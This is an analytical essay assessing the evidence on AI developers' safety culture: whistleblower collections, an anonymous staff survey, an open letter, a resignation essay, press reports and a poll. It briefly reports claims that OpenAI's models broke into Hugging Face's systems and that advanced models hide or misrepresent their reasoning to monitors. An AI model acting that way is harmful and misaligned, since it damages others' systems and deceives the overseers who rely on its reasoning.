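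A separate collection of stories from AIWI covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports, and describes what each person raised, what it achieved and what they lost by raising it. According to AIWI, one insider's testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and another's reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The cases come from big technology companies as well as AI developers, and the six named people are all whistleblowers whose disclosures became known. An engineer who gave up after a warning had no effect is much less likely to appear in such a collection. The stories can therefore show what speaking up has sometimes achieved, but not how likely an employee is to get a similar result.

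### How AIWI's staff survey tries to verify people it cannot identify

AIWI has also invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous five-minute survey, with an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, which channels exist and how companies evaluate concerns. The last topic makes the survey unusually relevant here because it is about practice. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey's structure and questions.

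AIWI describes four checks to keep out people who have never worked at these companies. It recruits through routes that give a first indication of who is answering and where they work. It monitors how people move through the survey for inconsistent patterns. It includes trivial questions that only staff of these companies should be able to answer. Afterwards, it looks for contradictory answers and removes responses that seem to be in bad faith.

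How well the checks work depends on how many impostors fill in the form. Suppose 100 employees and 400 outsiders do so, and the checks let through 90% of the employees and 5% of the outsiders. AIWI would then accept 90 genuine responses and 20 false ones, so 18% of its data would come from impostors. With only 40 outsiders, the share would be about 2%. A question about company trivia may also exclude a new recruit and let through a former employee or an employee's partner.

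The first check reduces anonymity. If AIWI gave a separate link to a group of 12 people, anyone with access to the data would know that a response through that link probably came from one of them. AIWI does not explain its recruitment routes in enough detail to show whether this could happen, and explaining them fully would help impostors.

AIWI also advertises "no metadata collection", but its second check relies on metadata about how people complete the survey. It may mean that it records no internet addresses or device details. That would be a sensible distinction, but AIWI should state it explicitly, because people who build software are likely to notice the discrepancy and wonder about the other promises.

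AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt it. This is a clever way to reduce self-presentation, but it means readers won't learn whether all six developers have a problem or only one does.

AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results. When it does, the first figures to look for are how many responses it accepted, how many it rejected, and how many accepted responses came from each company. Publishing totals by company does not require ranking the companies.

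### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter to the American government called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user copied the public list of signatories that day. The copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere.

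News outlets described the request differently. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI if needed. A CNN wire story, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the letter as a call to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. An engineer can want those tools without wanting a slowdown now. It is safest to treat the signatures as evidence for the request common to both descriptions, that the government should be able to slow development.

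Senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so the list should not be read as a revolt against management. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, which made signing safer for them and may have attracted a few people who had no strong view. The 533 signatures from Anthropic could reflect greater concern there, stronger encouragement to sign, or more conversation about the letter.

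The raw totals don't allow a comparison between companies either. Google and Meta have far more employees than Anthropic, but most of them don't work on advanced AI, and many may never have seen the letter. Nobody can work out a signing rate without knowing how many people at each company had a real chance to sign.

The signatories, whom ABC11 calls "top staffers", range from chief scientists, founders and a chief executive at the top of the list to a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer further down. Everyone's opinion counts equally on a question of public policy, but people in those last three jobs are less likely to have watched a release decision, so we can't assume that every signatory has witnessed one.

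Of everything in the letter, the 267 anonymous signatures bear most directly on candour. At least one came from someone at Anthropic who evidently saw a risk in being identified, even though the chief executive had signed under his own name. That person may have been worried about a future employer, online abuse or a visa application, so the signature doesn't show that anyone feared Anthropic.

Readers can check that the 867 named people exist and work where the list says. If they do, the letter is strong evidence that hundreds of employees of the leading developers were willing to support the request in public. It does not describe how developers handle objections before a release. Seventy signatories added comments, which are the closest thing in the letter to interview answers, although each writer chose what to write about.

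### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to a Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Few people outside the company's leadership could have seen so many releases up close.

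His main claims differ in kind. He wrote that OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. The company uses that term itself, so this description is hardly in dispute. He also wrote that OpenAI sprints from launch to launch and fails to take the care he believes it needs to. This is a judgement, though an informed one. His view that advanced AI requires safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation is a policy position that an outsider could hold with equal justification.

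An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The quoted claim is more useful than a general assurance because it is about practice. It doesn't contradict Robinson, since a company can hold back one model and still rush the next. He and the spokesperson may disagree mainly about how often the company needs to slow down.

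Examining the 12 launches could narrow the disagreement. For each one, a researcher would want to know how many days passed between the last safety result and the release, whether anyone asked for a delay, and whether the date moved. The researcher could ask Robinson what he remembers of each launch and ask OpenAI for the calendar. The spokesperson's reply would look much stronger if four of the 12 dates had moved at the request of safety staff, while Robinson's description would look much stronger if none had.

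Robinson's name on the essay gives OpenAI someone to contradict and readers a career to check. It also commits him to a public position.

People who appear on camera commit themselves even more firmly. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published video testimonials about AI risk, and one of the speakers, Neel Nanda of Google, also signed "Pacing the Frontier". Viewers can see who is speaking and hear them say it. But this format tends to exclude anyone who needs anonymity, and the producer chooses whom to film and which footage to keep. Such testimonials would be much more valuable as evidence if producers also published the unedited recordings and the number of people who declined to take part.

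### A dozen employees and two dozen sources

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The New York Times then spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google about the reaction inside the companies. The resulting article, which The Irish Times reprinted, gives the number of sources for each of its main claims about what happened in private, a careful practice that others should copy.

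Nine people described how employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered in July to discuss what to do after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Six said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Two had attended a meeting at which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Their eyewitness accounts are better evidence of what he said than a larger number of accounts describing a mood.

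The article also quotes messages from a chat group at Anthropic. One employee wrote approvingly, "Jacob took the group chat public." Messages written at the time are free of hindsight, but someone chose which ones to show the reporters. People who join a group to discuss the dangers of AI aren't a cross-section of the company, so the claim in one message that Coxon had expressed what "we've all been saying" applies to the group at most.

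The article includes no statement from a company spokesperson, but it presents the companies' position through Altman's remarks to staff and an essay in which Amodei called for slower progress. It also describes the executives' difficulties: Chinese competition, planned stock market listings, and the fear that an agreement among rivals to slow down would break antitrust law. Its sources for the antitrust concern are two people with knowledge of the matter.

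Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources, only some of whom worked at the companies, and described them as familiar with the internal debates. Outsiders who took no part in those debates knew of them only secondhand, and Mills doesn't separate the two groups when she reports what "sources said".

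According to the headline, AI employees are warning of models "too powerful to ever release", but the insiders in the article are divided. Some think the problem can be solved, while others doubt it and want companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, but this fear is not a report that executives had done so.

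Mills's sources also made technical claims, for example that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Test logs could settle such claims far more easily than further interviews could.

In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson pointed to delays in an early stage of training a recent model, which had allowed more time for security work.

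These replies deserve the same scrutiny as the complaints. "May slow down" is a promise and "could slow" is a prediction, but the delay at Anthropic is an event with a date, a length and somebody who asked for it. If a worried engineer asked for it and management agreed, it would be direct evidence that objections can work there. It would not show that if the security team had planned the delay from the beginning. Neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, addresses the charge that executives are out of touch, though that is hard to refute with a spokesperson's statement. Anthropic had also gone public by then, so investors were also reading what it told the press.

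Other interviewers have promised more protection and published less detail. According to a podcast summary by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading labs. She found that almost none of them knew what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and that they acknowledge the risks of AI but keep building it. Long conversations like these are good for understanding motives, but nobody else can check them, and they mostly concern society at large rather than what happens at work before a release.

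### The poll behind the 82% figure

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

The question was broader than the headline. It asked whether respondents had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. An engineer who let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a sales presentation would count, even if she had never worried about safety. On these figures alone, the share who had kept quiet about safety could be anything from zero to 82%.

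As reported, the question also has no time limit, so it covers a whole career. If someone has a one-in-five chance of keeping quiet in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of keeping quiet at least once in eight years is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A workplace where four in five people never keep quiet in a given year could therefore produce the same headline result.

The figure can't yet be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic because it is not established how many people took part, how the agency found them or what made someone an "AI worker". Mousicos describes the respondents as people working directly on the technology, which could include someone who adds another company's chatbot to a shop's website. The result could be 82% even if every respondent from a leading developer said no. For example, if the agency had questioned 500 people and only ten worked at leading developers,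 410 yes answers from the other 490 would produce that figure.

So the headline can't be applied to the leading developers. The poll may be a reasonable survey of some wider group, and nothing shows that the true figure at those companies is low, but the result should barely change a reader's estimate for them.

Another large survey shows how much the findings depend on who counts as an AI researcher. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers about the technology's risks, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that most were not preoccupied with the idea that AI might end humanity. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave a very different impression. The two results don't conflict, because the survey covered researchers across the profession, while Field's group sought out people with something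 to say about the automation of AI research.

### The accounts side by side

| Account | Who answered | Protection | Who selected the material | What others can check | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's report | Some staff among more than 200 experts | Speakers and companies unnamed | Gladstone AI | Very little | Some lab staff had serious worries by early 2024 |
| FAR AI's interviews | 17 AI safety experts | Many speakers named | One researcher | His questions and his stated limits | The range of views among people worried about AI |
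| AIWI's interviews | Insiders willing to talk to a campaign group | Names withheld | AIWI | The companies' published policies | Some insiders did not know or trust their reporting channel |
| AIWI's survey | Employees of six developers who choose to respond | Anonymous form | AIWI | Nothing until it publishes | Nothing yet |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 people on the first day | Names optional | Each signatory | Names and employers of 867 people | Hundreds of staff publicly back a way to slow AI |
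| Robinson's essay | One former employee | None | Robinson and The Atlantic | His career and the launch dates | A well-placed insider considers OpenAI too hasty |
| The New York Times | A dozen employees | Mostly unnamed | The reporters | Public posts; Altman's remarks | Staff organised and urged executives to pause |
| Axios | More than two dozen people inside and outside | Unnamed | The reporter | The delays and new rules the companies mention | Staff at two companies disagree over release and training |
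| Movchan Agency's poll | People the agency counted as AI workers | Not established | The agency | The sample, once described | Nothing about the leading developers |

### Where the sources agree

The most widely shared view is that AI is advancing faster than people are learning to make it safe. Robinson, the employees who spoke to The New York Times and the sources who spoke to Axios all hold this view, as do some of the people running the companies. Amodei has written that developers must slow the pace. A critic who has resigned and a chief executive with a product to sell usually have different reasons to slant their accounts, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two critics. But it is weaker than it seems, because warning that one's product is almost too powerful can also impress investors. It is also an opinion about the technology, which a company could hold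 whether it handles its engineers' objections well or badly.

The accounts also agree that some staff limit what they say, and this is the best-supported claim about safety culture in the material. Gladstone's informants wanted to keep their influence, AIWI's informants expected quiet reprisals, and 267 people signed a letter anonymously. OpenAI's former exit agreements support the same conclusion and, as documents, don't depend on anyone's memory or mood.

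However, employees of leading companies told Field and colleagues that their employers encouraged discussion of the dangers, and The New York Times found staff taking their fears directly to executives. Perhaps staff can talk freely inside the company and only worry about talking outside it. Or perhaps a company can be very open to someone saying at lunch that AI might end the world, but hostile to someone saying in a meeting that a particular release should wait. The accounts gathered so far contain many remarks about the general danger and almost none about delaying a particular release, so the main question of the example study remains unanswered for every real developer.

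The letter and the two articles share sources, so they are not three independent confirmations. The New York Times named four people who had signed the letter, "Pacing the Frontier": Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, contributes to all three accounts, because Mills also quotes one of his posts. Amodei appears in all three as well.

The overlap among unnamed speakers could be larger. If Axios had 25 sources and The New York Times had 12, they heard from 25 to 37 people in total, and any employees among them may also have signed the letter. Even different people may repeat one another. Two of The New York Times' sources said some employees had joked to colleagues that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private chat groups they belonged to.

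Companies' official answers to METR and the Future of Life Institute came through a different channel, but they can't confirm what an engineer felt able to say. Reporters and researchers could do more to make their accounts independent. A journalist can protect sources and still tell readers how many of two dozen people came through the same introduction, and how many saw the events they described.

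### Opinion at one moment and change over time

The accounts gathered so far don't show whether employees have become more worried. A few unnamed employees confided in Gladstone in 2024, and more than 1,100 signed a letter in 2026, but the increase could reflect a greater willingness to speak. If 1,000 employees were worried in both years, and 2% of them were willing to say so in 2024 and 50% in 2026, outsiders would hear from 20 people and then from 500. The developers have also grown, and signing a letter takes less courage than describing one's employer's failings to a government contractor.

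Staff have become more willing to speak publicly. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that people had long been afraid of seeming alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". He has an interest in saying so, but the order of events fits his description. Private meetings in July were followed by Coxon's resignation in September and, within days, public statements from colleagues at three companies. These events don't establish whether anyone now finds it easier to delay a release.

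Most of the remaining material, including the letter and McLean's interviews, records opinion at one moment. Robinson could compare 12 launches, which makes him a potentially excellent witness to change, but the judgements Reuters reported concern how OpenAI works now. Axios's sources described a widening gap, without an earlier measurement to compare it with.

The clearest claims about changes in practice come from the companies themselves. OpenAI says it has new safety requirements, and Anthropic says it delayed part of a model's training. These claims are self-serving but could be true. Dated copies of the old and new requirements would establish the first, and the training schedules from before and after the delay would establish the second. Finding out whether staff brought about either change would take interviews.

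The best-documented change is OpenAI's removal of its exit terms in 2024. It has a clear before and after, but it is narrow, since it concerns only what people may say after they leave.

The launch-day copy of "Pacing the Frontier" could also serve as a baseline. In July 2027, a researcher could use public career profiles to find how many of the 867 named signatories had left their companies, and compare their departure rate with that of colleagues in similar jobs who had not signed. If 25% of the signatories had left and only 15% of the others, the difference would be worth investigating, but the profiles wouldn't show who had been forced out and who had chosen to leave. Coxon, who signed in July and resigned in September, would count among the departures, though by his own account he left because he was afraid of the technology.
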